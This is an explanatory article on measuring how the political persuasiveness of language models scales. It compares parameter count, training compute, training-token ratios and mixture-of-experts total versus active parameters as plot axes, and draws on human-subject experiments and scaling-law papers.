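# Parameters, training compute, release date or benchmark score as the axis for AI persuasion scaling

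## What a persuasion scaling plot measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write political arguments that change people's opinions. Researchers have begun to ask whether larger models are more persuasive, and they usually show the results in a scaling plot. Each point is one model. Its height shows the model's persuasive effect, measured in an experiment on people. Its horizontal position shows the model's size, training compute, release date or benchmark score, whichever is used as the scale axis. The slope of a line through the points is the change in persuasive effect per unit of the scale axis.

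Researchers commonly measure scale by a model's number of parameters, the amount of computation used to train it, its release date, or its score on general benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The same models can show a clear trend on one of these axes and little or no trend on another, so the choice of axis affects what a reader concludes.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

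Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that the only reliable measure of persuasion is a change in the attitudes of real people who have seen the model's output. Measuring persuasion therefore requires an experiment, whereas a computer can mark a maths test.

The preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run in April and May 2024 with 25,982 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of ten policy issues. They then assigned 75% of participants to read a message written by AI, 5% to read one written by a human, and 20% to a control group that read nothing. Each participant in the AI group read a message from a randomly chosen model. Everyone then answered four questions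 about their assigned issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

The main conversation experiments work the same way, but with a chat of two to ten turns instead of a single message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) asked UK adults whether they opposed or supported a policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. One such policy was reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The study reversed the scoring of the "bad idea" question so that a higher number always meant more support.

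The persuasive effect is the average attitude of the people who saw the model's arguments minus the average attitude of the control group. If people who talked to an invented Model A average 54 and the control group averages 50, the model's persuasive effect is 4 percentage points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in politics, age and everything else, so the arguments are the likely cause of the gap. The control group also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a news story that broke during the survey. In the conversation experiments, participants answered the attitude questions before and after the chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues explain in the preprint that they adjusted for the earlier answers to make the estimates more precise.

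Every estimate comes with an interval, usually a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose ranges would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in all three conversation studies. Its estimated effects were reassuringly similar, at 8.43, 8.45 and 8.62 points, with intervals of roughly 7.9 to 8.9, 7.2 to 9.7 and 7.8 to 9.4. The smallest model they tested, Qwen1.5-0.5B from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an estimated effect of 1.24 points, with an interval from −0.02 to 2.51. That interval just includes zero, so the model may have had no persuasive effect.

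A percentage point here is a point on the attitude scale, not a percentage of people persuaded. Model A's 4 points could mean that everyone moved by 4, or that one person in ten moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. The average also depends on who is included. Across the conditions in the conversation experiments, the mean effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 for those who had disagreed at the start. The effect also fades. In one comparison, GPT-4o's effect fell from 8.8 points immediately after the chat to 3.2 a month later.

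The effect also depends on the message format, the prompt and the issue. In the same study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, much less than its conversations did. Across models, the effect was 10.6 points when the prompt told them to argue with facts and evidence, and 8.3 when it told them only to be persuasive. In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effect of an average-sized model varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

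This makes it risky to plot models from separate studies together. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared pooled results for GPT-3 and 3.5, the GPT-4 models, and two Claude models. It found no significant difference between the three groups, but it could easily have missed a real one, because the largest group had only five results and the studies differed in task and message. The better plots compare models within a single experiment, or at least adjust for which experiment each estimate came from.

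### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a mathematical formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. The number of parameters ranges from under a billion in small models to hundreds of billions in large ones. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Post-training is all the training after that, including chat tuning, which turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the answers its developer wants.

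Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Persuasion studies generally count only pre-training. Compute rises with the number of parameters, because a larger model needs more operations per token, and with the number of training tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats compute, dataset size and model size as the three primary factors in training.

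In the conversation experiments, Qwen1.5-0.5B took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to pre-train, and xAI's Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, some 64,000 times as much. On a linear axis one metre long, with Grok-3 at the far end, Meta's Llama3-70B would sit 14 millimetres from zero and Qwen1.5-0.5B less than a fiftieth of a millimetre from it. Nearly every model in the study would be crowded together at the left edge. A logarithmic axis spreads them out by giving each tenfold increase in compute the same width.

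The logarithmic axis also suits the way pre-training improves with scale. Developers measure pre-training by its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the classic result that loss falls as a power of scale, with exponents of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the loss by only about 3%, and multiplying it by ten cuts it by about 11%. Because this pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, it makes sense to use an axis on which equal distances represent equal multiples of scale.

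Persuasion may not follow the same pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that as models grow, performance on some tasks rises and falls, and on others it gets worse. Experiments have to establish whether persuasive effect climbs steadily on a logarithmic axis.

### How to read a slope

Go back to Model A, with its 4 points, and suppose that its developer spent 10²³ FLOP on it. Suppose also that the slope is 2 points per tenfold increase in compute. Then

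persuasive effect = 4 + 2 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²³)

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP should score 6, one with 10²⁵ should score 8, and one with 10²⁶ should score 10. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points. A doubling is about three tenths of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so it adds about 0.6 points.

These models form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which looks like steady progress, but on an ordinary axis they form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, which looks like progress running out. Both plots are accurate, because each tenfold increase in compute adds two points but requires far more compute than the last. The rise from 4 to 6 points took an extra 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the rise from 8 to 10 took a hundred times that. Hackenburg and colleagues print their results on both kinds of axis.

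Slopes from different papers need to be in the same units before they can be compared. The single-message experiment used natural logarithms, in which one unit is a factor of about 2.7, while the conversation experiments used base 10. Model A's slope of 2 points per tenfold increase would be 0.87 in natural-log units, which could be misread as less than half as steep. The slope also depends on which quantity is on the axis. If a developer multiplies both parameters and training tokens by ten, compute goes up about a hundredfold, so a gain of 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters is 1 point per tenfold increase in compute.

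The straight-line trend is an assumption, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested on the conversation data. They fitted both a straight line and a flexible curve and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The curve did no better, so they kept the line.

### Four questions for one plot

People bring at least four different questions to these plots, and an axis that suits one may be poor for another.

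One use of a persuasion scaling plot is to estimate the causal effect of scale on persuasion, with all else fixed. This requires models that differ in scale and little else. Researchers partly achieve this by choosing models from the same family and giving them identical post-training. But they randomly assign only the participants, which supports a causal estimate of each model's persuasive effect, shown by the height of its point. The slope across models is not a causal estimate of the effect of scale, because developers chose the models' sizes and changed other things along with them.

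A forecast of how persuasive next year's models will be can't assume that only scale will change. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the conversation experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two versions of one frontier model released seven months apart, with the same scale but different post-training. The difference in their persuasiveness was larger than the gain the researchers' statistical models predict from a hundredfold increase in compute, so a forecast from scale alone would have missed it. Forecasts also extend beyond the observed models, where the choice of curve starts to matter. For hypothetical models a hundred times larger than the largest size assumed in the single-message experiment, one curve implied a gain of about 1 point and another perhaps 5.

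A persuasion scaling plot can also help show who can obtain a model of a given persuasiveness. The reader picks a level on the vertical axis and finds the cheapest model that reaches it. Access depends on what the model costs to train and run, whether its developer lets people download it, and what people do to it afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o, by having a second model pick the most promising of several draft replies. That second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the result didn't come from the small model alone.

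The last question, for a regulator or safety team, is which models to test before release. Experiments on people are slow and expensive. The conversation studies took 76,977 participants to cover 19 models, and nobody will do that for every new release. A safety team therefore needs a cheap way to choose candidates for testing. The method can be crude, though a false alarm wastes an experiment and a miss means that a highly persuasive model is released untested.

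### What makes a good scale axis

Four tests apply to every candidate.

- Can anyone measure it? Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish the parameter count and often the number of training tokens. Many others publish neither. For GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, Hackenburg and colleagues had to assume 300 billion parameters, when unconfirmed reports put the figure near 1.7 trillion.
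- Does one unit mean the same for every model? Llama3-8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B, but its pre-training took about twice the compute because Meta used far more text. A billion parameters buys different things in the two cases.
- Does it vary separately from post-training? If the largest models also get the most elaborate post-training, a slope mixes the two and no amount of extra participants will separate them. Researchers can break the link by post-training every model themselves, which they can do fully only with open-weight models. This is the test that matters most for the causal question. A forecaster may be happy to fail it.
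- Do researchers know the value before they run the persuasion experiment? A developer can state planned compute before training starts, whereas a benchmark score has to wait for a finished model. Either is early enough to decide whom to test. The order also guards against picking whichever axis happens to give the tidiest line. In the conversation study the researchers had registered the line through all models in advance, but they hadn't registered the separate lines for models they tuned themselves and models that developers had tuned, so those deserve a little more caution.

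## Parameter count and the amount of training data

Parameter count is the easiest scale axis to use because developers of open-weight models usually put it in the model's name. Qwen1.5-7B, for example, has about 7 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues used this axis in their single-message experiment, which is the main test of whether models with more parameters write more persuasive messages.

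### How the single-message experiment worked

The researchers chose 24 models. Twenty-two were open-weight models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, mostly with similar designs and training text. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading closed models at the time.

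A model that has only been pre-trained follows instructions poorly, and developers' own chat versions differ in ways that outsiders can't see. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore trained the pre-trained version of each open model on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, which covered general tasks and weren't meant to teach persuasion. In a pilot with 2,325 people, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B and three versions they had each trained on a different public set of examples.

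Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720 messages. The issues included abolishing the electoral college, tightening border restrictions, and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. For comparison, the researchers added ten human-written messages that had persuaded people in an earlier study.

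Hackenburg and colleagues sorted the models into four size groups and gave each group the same share of the 25,982 participants. The smallest group contained fourteen models, while the largest contained only two closed models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each small model therefore had roughly 350 participants and each closed model roughly 2,400, so the estimates for small models are much noisier.

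The researchers first estimated the persuasive effect of each message relative to the control group. They then pooled those estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effects to differ. The meta-analysis fitted a line relating persuasive effect to the natural logarithm of parameter count. It allowed messages, models and issues to vary around that line, and the slope to vary from issue to issue.

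### How much the larger models gained

For a model of 37.9 billion parameters, the average in the sample, the estimated effect was 5.77 points. The slope was 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.87. As a formula:

persuasive effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

A doubling adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm and therefore about 0.87 points of persuasion. A tenfold increase adds 2.3 to the logarithm and about 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3.

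Whether 2.9 points is a lot depends on the comparison. It is half the effect of an average-sized model, and between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters the line rises by 4.7 points, which is hard to call slight. The abstract of the published paper, in which Hackenburg and colleagues softened the wording of their preprint, describes the leading models as "only slightly more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

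The evidence for "slightly" comes from direct comparisons between models. Neither closed model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. But only about 350 people read Qwen1.5-7B's messages, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap. If the standard deviation of individual answers is 25 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on the measured difference is nearly 3 points either way.

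Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the trend levels off even on a logarithmic axis. Their preregistered model was a straight line, and adding squared and cubed terms didn't improve it. In an exploratory analysis for the published version, they compared five curves, and the best was a log-logistic curve, which climbs and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its lead over the straight line is modest, at about 9 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for comparing fits, and only 1.5 on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises the curve's extra adjustable number more heavily. When the researchers predicted each language model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 points with the log-logistic curve and 1.47 with the straight line.

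The data slightly favour a log-logistic curve, which has a ceiling, over a straight line. The choice matters mainly when extrapolating beyond the sample. At 30 trillion parameters, the log-logistic curve implies a gain of 1.25 points over the closed models, while the straight line implies 5.8.

The slope is also an average over ten issues. Its standard deviation between issues was 0.87 points, against an average of 1.26, so a larger model probably gained very little on some of them. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that effects on affirmative action were small and flattened early, while effects on veterans' healthcare were larger and had a steeper slope. They add that the returns may be more similar in relative terms. For example, a doubling that adds 1 point on an easy issue and half a point on a hard one could be the same proportional gain.

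### The assumed size of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus

Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for both closed models, a deliberately low bound, and the right-hand end of the plot depends on this assumption. They repeated the analysis with larger values, up to and beyond 1 trillion, and report substantively similar results.

Assuming a larger size for a model moves it to the right on the plot without changing its height, which makes the line shallower. For example, if a closed model is 4.7 points more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model, the slope between the two is 1.26 points per log unit at an assumed 300 billion parameters and 0.86 at 1.7 trillion, the figure in the unconfirmed reports. The sensitivity check supports the positive trend and the diminishing returns, but the exact slope depends on the assumed size. When the researchers assumed 1.7 trillion, the evidence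 for a curve with a ceiling grew stronger, and that curve's AIC was roughly 15 to 25 lower than those of the other curves.

The study counts active parameters, the weights a model uses for any one token, while the rumoured figure may be the total number of parameters.

The closed models also differ from the others in post-training. If their developers had trained them to be less persuasive, the study would underestimate how much persuasiveness increases with size. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is unlikely, because a developer worried about political persuasion would more plausibly train a model to refuse, and both closed models wrote every message they were asked for.

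### Comparisons within a family

A trend across all 24 models could arise because the developers of large models are also better at building models. To check this, Hackenburg and colleagues added a fixed effect for family, which gives each family its own baseline, so the slope comes from comparisons within families, such as between small and large Qwen1.5 models. The association with size remained. If the analysis treated each closed model as its own family, the guessed sizes of those models would also have had no effect on the slope, since a single model can't show a trend within its family. The association also remained when they excluded Pythia-70M, the smallest model, whose messages readers were unusually likely to attribute to an AI.

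Results are more mixed in experiments without human readers. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) had Qwen1.5 chat models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters try to persuade one another. Larger persuaders were at best marginally more persuasive, and sometimes slightly less. The 7-billion-parameter model changed its stated beliefs the most as a listener, so susceptibility didn't rise or fall steadily with size either. This is weak evidence about people, because a language model's stated beliefs may respond to different things than a person's do. The models also span less than an eightfold range of sizes. Over that range, the slope from the human experiment predicts a gain of only about 2.6 points, which noise could easily hide.

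Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models*, found a positive correlation between model size and persuasiveness on an automated benchmark. They also found that training aimed at persuasion could make smaller models outperform much larger ones, which is why it matters that the models in the human experiment were all tuned the same way.

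### Why larger models did better

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for features of the messages that might explain why larger models were more persuasive. They measured length, variety of vocabulary, readability, the share of moral and emotional words, and task completion. Only task completion significantly predicted persuasiveness. It was scored from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, keeping to the issue, and arguing for the side requested. Two of the researchers scored a sample of 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 agreed with their scores 96% of the time, so they used it to score the rest.

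Models that averaged 2 or less for task completion had no estimated persuasive effect. Between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness rose steeply with the score. Larger models scored higher, and both closed models scored the maximum of 3. When task completion was added to the meta-analysis, the slope for parameter count shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion stayed significant.

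After this adjustment, the slope for model size isn't significantly different from zero, but it may still be positive. With 24 models whose size and task completion rise together, the analysis can't separate their effects precisely. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, therefore overstated the result when it announced that the relationship between size and persuasiveness "disappeared".

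Model size could still matter even if its slope were exactly zero after adjusting for task completion. Suppose a small model and a large one both move readers by 6 points when they write a proper message and by nothing when they wander off topic. The large model always writes a proper message and the small one does so half the time, so their average effects are 6 and 3 points. Adjusting for the share of proper messages removes this difference, even though choosing the larger model doubles the effect. Size may affect persuasion through task completion, and in that case the adjustment removes the effect that the reader wanted to measure.

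The adjustment helps answer the narrower question of whether size does anything beyond making messages coherent and relevant. It doesn't seem to do much more in a 200-word message, for models of this generation. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about going further because they hadn't preregistered the analysis and didn't randomly assign size or task completion. The task completion score might track some other quality that they didn't measure.

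They do suggest that if larger models are more persuasive because they complete the task better, future models will gain little this way, because the best models already have perfect scores for task completion. But the score is based on three yes-or-no checks, which can't distinguish a dull argument from a brilliant one, so a model with a perfect score may still be able to become much more persuasive. The researchers also think larger models could have abilities that a 200-word message doesn't bring out. A stronger test would compare many models that all have perfect scores but differ widely in size.

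### The loss formula and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter

So far the horizontal axis has shown only parameter count. A model's quality also depends on how much text its developer trains it on, and developers have changed their minds about how much to use.

The classic account comes from a team at the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They modelled the pre-training loss as

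L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training data. The researchers estimated A, B, α and β from their training runs.

Training costs about 6 × N × D operations. With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the parameters must therefore halve the tokens. The lowest loss comes at the point where a small shift in either direction no longer helps. Calculus puts that point where

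α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why this leads to a roughly constant ratio of training tokens to parameters. The estimates of α and β are nearly equal. If they were exactly equal, the formula would reduce to D ÷ N = (B ÷ A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the compute budget. With α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

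Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. A plot with parameter count on its horizontal axis would have put Chinchilla to the left of Gopher, even though Chinchilla scored higher.

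Before Chinchilla, parameter count was a reasonable proxy for training compute. GPT-3, Gopher and most other large models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so compute rose almost in proportion to size. Once developers began to vary the amount of training text, parameter count no longer tracked compute as closely.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only an estimate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published estimates for the formula don't fit the data reconstructed from the original paper. The best ratio also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that for Gopher's compute budget, one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, fitted on one dataset, gives an optimum of 40 billion parameters (about 60 tokens per parameter), while another method on another dataset gives 73 billion (about 18). A running list of such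 estimates kept by the commentator Thompson (2023) includes optima as low as 8 and as high as 192 tokens per parameter.

### Why developers train small models on so much text

Many open-weight models are now trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the ratios for some of the models in the conversation experiments, calculated from the parameter and token counts that Hackenburg and colleagues report. Llama3-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter.

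| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 4,800 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 571 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion | 4 trillion | 286 |
| Llama3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 42 |
| Llama3-405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 |

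These developers had a reason to depart from the formula. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer also has to pay to run the model every time someone uses it, and that cost rises with the number of parameters, so it can make sense to spend more on training to get a smaller model.

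With the round values above (α and β both 0.35, and B 2.85 times A), the formula predicts the same loss for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens as for one with 34 billion parameters trained on about 680 billion tokens. The smaller model takes about five times as much compute to train, but with less than a quarter of the parameters it is much cheaper to run and fits on more modest hardware. For a model that answers millions of questions a day, the savings soon exceed the cost of the extra training. These figures are only indicative, because the calculation applies the formula well beyond the ratios of tokens to parameters on which Hoffmann and colleagues built it.

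According to *Scaling laws*, an online textbook chapter, Meta's own analysis put the optimum for its compute budget at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, is close to that optimum. Its 8-billion-parameter model, by contrast, was trained on 94 times as many tokens as a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give, which the chapter attributes to the lower cost of serving a small model.

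The ratio of training tokens to parameters can also change between versions of a model of the same size. Qwen1.5-72B had 42 tokens per parameter and its successor, Qwen2-72B, had 96, according to *Training tokens per parameter*, a table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. The two sit at practically the same point on a parameter axis, though Alibaba trained the later one on more than twice as much text. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that performance at the frontier becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. More training text, better data and better methods all contribute to this by letting a model of fixed size do more.

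### What this means for a persuasion plot

Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B are close together on a parameter axis, and the slope from the single-message experiment predicts a difference in persuasion of less than 0.2 points between them. Llama3-8B was trained on nearly four times as much text. If the extra text makes it more persuasive, a plot against parameter count can show the gain only as scatter around the line.

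Training data can also bias the slope of the line. If the largest models in a sample were also trained on the most text, the slope includes some of the effect of the data. Comparing models within a family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the Qwen1.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the 7-billion one on 4 trillion and the 72-billion one on 3 trillion. Comparing the smallest with the middle one probably overstates the effect of parameters alone, and comparing the middle one with the largest probably understates it.

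In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of pre-training tokens predicted persuasiveness far less well than parameter count did. One likely reason is that token counts vary much less across the models in the table, by a factor of about 6 compared with 810 for parameters. Token count also barely changes within a model family, so it mostly indicates which developer made the model.

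The loss formula suggests another reason. At very high ratios of tokens to parameters, a model's loss is limited more by its parameter count than by its training text. With the same round values as before, doubling the parameters of Llama3-8B would cut the part of its loss that training can remove by about 18%, while doubling its tokens would cut it by about 4%. Either change would double the training compute. A plot that ignored parameter count would therefore lose a good deal of information about the quality of small models trained on this much text.

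Parameter count works best for the causal question within a family of models that had similar amounts of training text and identical post-training. A plot that compares families should at least show each model's token count. Parameter count is a better guide to access, because it largely determines how much memory a model needs and what each answer costs. Size therefore helps show whether a persuasive model can run on a laptop, but that conclusion will date quickly, since next year's model of the same size may well be better.

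## Mixture-of-experts and distilled models

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters, so the parameter count determines both the memory the model needs and the compute it uses per token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so its memory depends on its total parameters and its compute per token depends on the active ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models now have this design, so anyone who plots them by size has to choose which count to use.

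### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes a token

Inside a language model, each token is a list of numbers that a stack of layers updates in turn. A layer has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many blocks, the experts, and adds a small network, the router, to choose among them. For each token:

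1. The router calculates a relevance score for every expert from the token's numbers.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores. The developer fixes k in advance.
3. Those experts process the token, while the others do no work on it.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, usually with more weight on the experts that scored higher, and passes the result on. The next layer has its own router and its own experts.

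Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, define the total parameter count as everything in the network. The active count covers the selected experts and the parts that every token passes through, such as attention. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* page, for example, lists 128 experts with 4 active per token, 119 billion total parameters and 6 billion active ones. If s is the size of the shared parts and x is the size of one expert, added up over all layers, then

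s + 128x = 119 billion

s + 4x = 6 billion

Each expert therefore has about 0.9 billion parameters, and the shared parts have about 2.4 billion. The model uses 5% of its parameters on each token but only 3% of its experts, because it uses the shared parts on every token.

Total parameters determine how much memory a mixture-of-experts model needs, because the next token may need any of the experts and so all of them have to stay in memory. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the file for Large 4, Mistral's largest model, is about 610 gigabytes even after compression to 4 bits per parameter, and that Mistral specifies four data-centre GPUs to run it. A dense model with as many parameters as Large 4 activates for each token would take about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

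Active parameters determine the computation per token, since idle experts perform no operations. Abnar and colleagues checked this by counting the operations in each part of a mixture-of-experts model. The usual formula for training compute, with active parameters in place of total parameters, came close to their count at every level of sparsity.

### Total and active counts in current models

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion total parameters. Its active parameter count is 49 billion in Mistral's documentation, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), but about 52 billion in the model card released with the weights, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The table also includes Mistral Small 4 and Large 4's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, whose figures come from Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) page. The figures for the Chinese models come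 from a comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral's new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 20–21 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 19 |
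| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 20 |

Large 4 has 2.6 times as many total parameters as Meta's dense Llama3-405B, but fewer active parameters than Llama3-70B. Its positions on the total-parameter and active-parameter axes are about 1.3 orders of magnitude apart. The line from the single-message experiment predicts a persuasive effect of 6.1 points from its 49 billion active parameters and 10.0 points from its 1.05 trillion total parameters. The higher prediction extrapolates well beyond the model sizes in that experiment, but the 3.9-point gap is as large as many of the differences between models that persuasion researchers try to explain.

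The choice between total and active parameters also changes the slope, as the assumed size of GPT-4-Turbo did. If Large 4 were 4 points more persuasive than a dense model with 7 billion parameters, the slope between them would be 1.8 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, or 4.7 points per tenfold increase in active parameters. A plot that mixes dense and mixture-of-experts models therefore needs to specify which count it uses. The single-message experiment used active parameters.

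In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) instead listed models' total parameters, marking mixtures of experts with an asterisk. They ran nine automated persuasion tests on fifteen models, three of them mixtures of experts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is listed at 552 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the dense Mistral-Medium-3.5, which has 128 billion, but its active parameters number only an eighth of Mistral's total. This doesn't affect the results, because the researchers compared the models' rankings with benchmark scores rather than size, but a reader who plotted persuasiveness against the listed sizes could easily get the order wrong.

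Neither total nor active parameter count reliably ranks current models by quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about three times as large as V4.1 Flash by both counts, but it scored 36 to V4.1 Flash's 39 on Artificial Analysis's index of general benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Optimal sparsity and dense-equivalent size

A mixture-of-experts model's total and active parameter counts could be replaced with a single number, its dense-equivalent size. This is the size of the dense model that would reach the same pre-training loss on the same amount of text. Estimating it requires a formula for how the loss depends on both counts.

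Abnar and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. They varied the sparsity, which is the share of experts that a token doesn't use, from 0 to 98%. They then extended the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to

L(N, D, S) = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β + c ÷ (1 − S)^λ + d ÷ ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is now the total number of parameters, S is the sparsity, and D is still the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The c term lets the loss vary with sparsity at any size, and the d term lets the effect of sparsity depend on size. Since 1 − S is roughly the fraction of parameters that are active, the d term depends only on the number of active parameters if δ and γ are equal.

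At each compute budget, the best models at higher sparsity had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower loss. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same budget covers more training text. With no limit on total size, the loss kept falling as sparsity rose. When the researchers fixed the total size instead, the loss was lowest at a particular level of sparsity, which for models up to about 500 million parameters was usually zero (an ordinary dense model). *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern in total parameters, active parameters and loss at five compute budgets, using new training runs and a different definition of sparsity.

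*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) fits a law in which loss is lower when more of the experts are active. This law compares models with the same total number of parameters, whereas Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same training compute, so the two results need not conflict. Activating more experts helps a model of a given size, but it also uses compute that could have been used to train on more text.

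A common rule of thumb estimates a mixture-of-experts model's dense-equivalent size as the square root of the product of its total and active parameters. For Large 4 that is about 227 billion, halfway between its total and active counts on a logarithmic axis. At that size, the single-message line would predict a persuasive effect of 8.0 points. The rule implies that a developer could double the total count and halve the active count without changing the model's quality.

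The rule has little direct support. The formula from Abnar and colleagues is a sum of separate terms, which doesn't reduce to a product of the two counts. Which count matters more depends on which term is larger, so no fixed conversion holds for every model. *Towards Principled Design* compares how well the counts predict loss, using R², the share of the variation that a fit explains. R² was 0.926 for total parameters alone, 0.641 for active parameters alone, and 0.988 for both together with an interaction between them. Both counts therefore help predict loss, and total parameters may deserve more weight than the square root gives them. The comparison isn't decisive, because R² also depends on how widely each count varied among the models, and the two counts rose together, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate.

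*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes other laws based on the number of experts, their size, or the share that is active. Persuasion researchers have no standard conversion to adopt. The experiments are also small. The largest compute budget that Abnar and colleagues tested is a seventh of the compute used to pre-train Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the conversation experiments.

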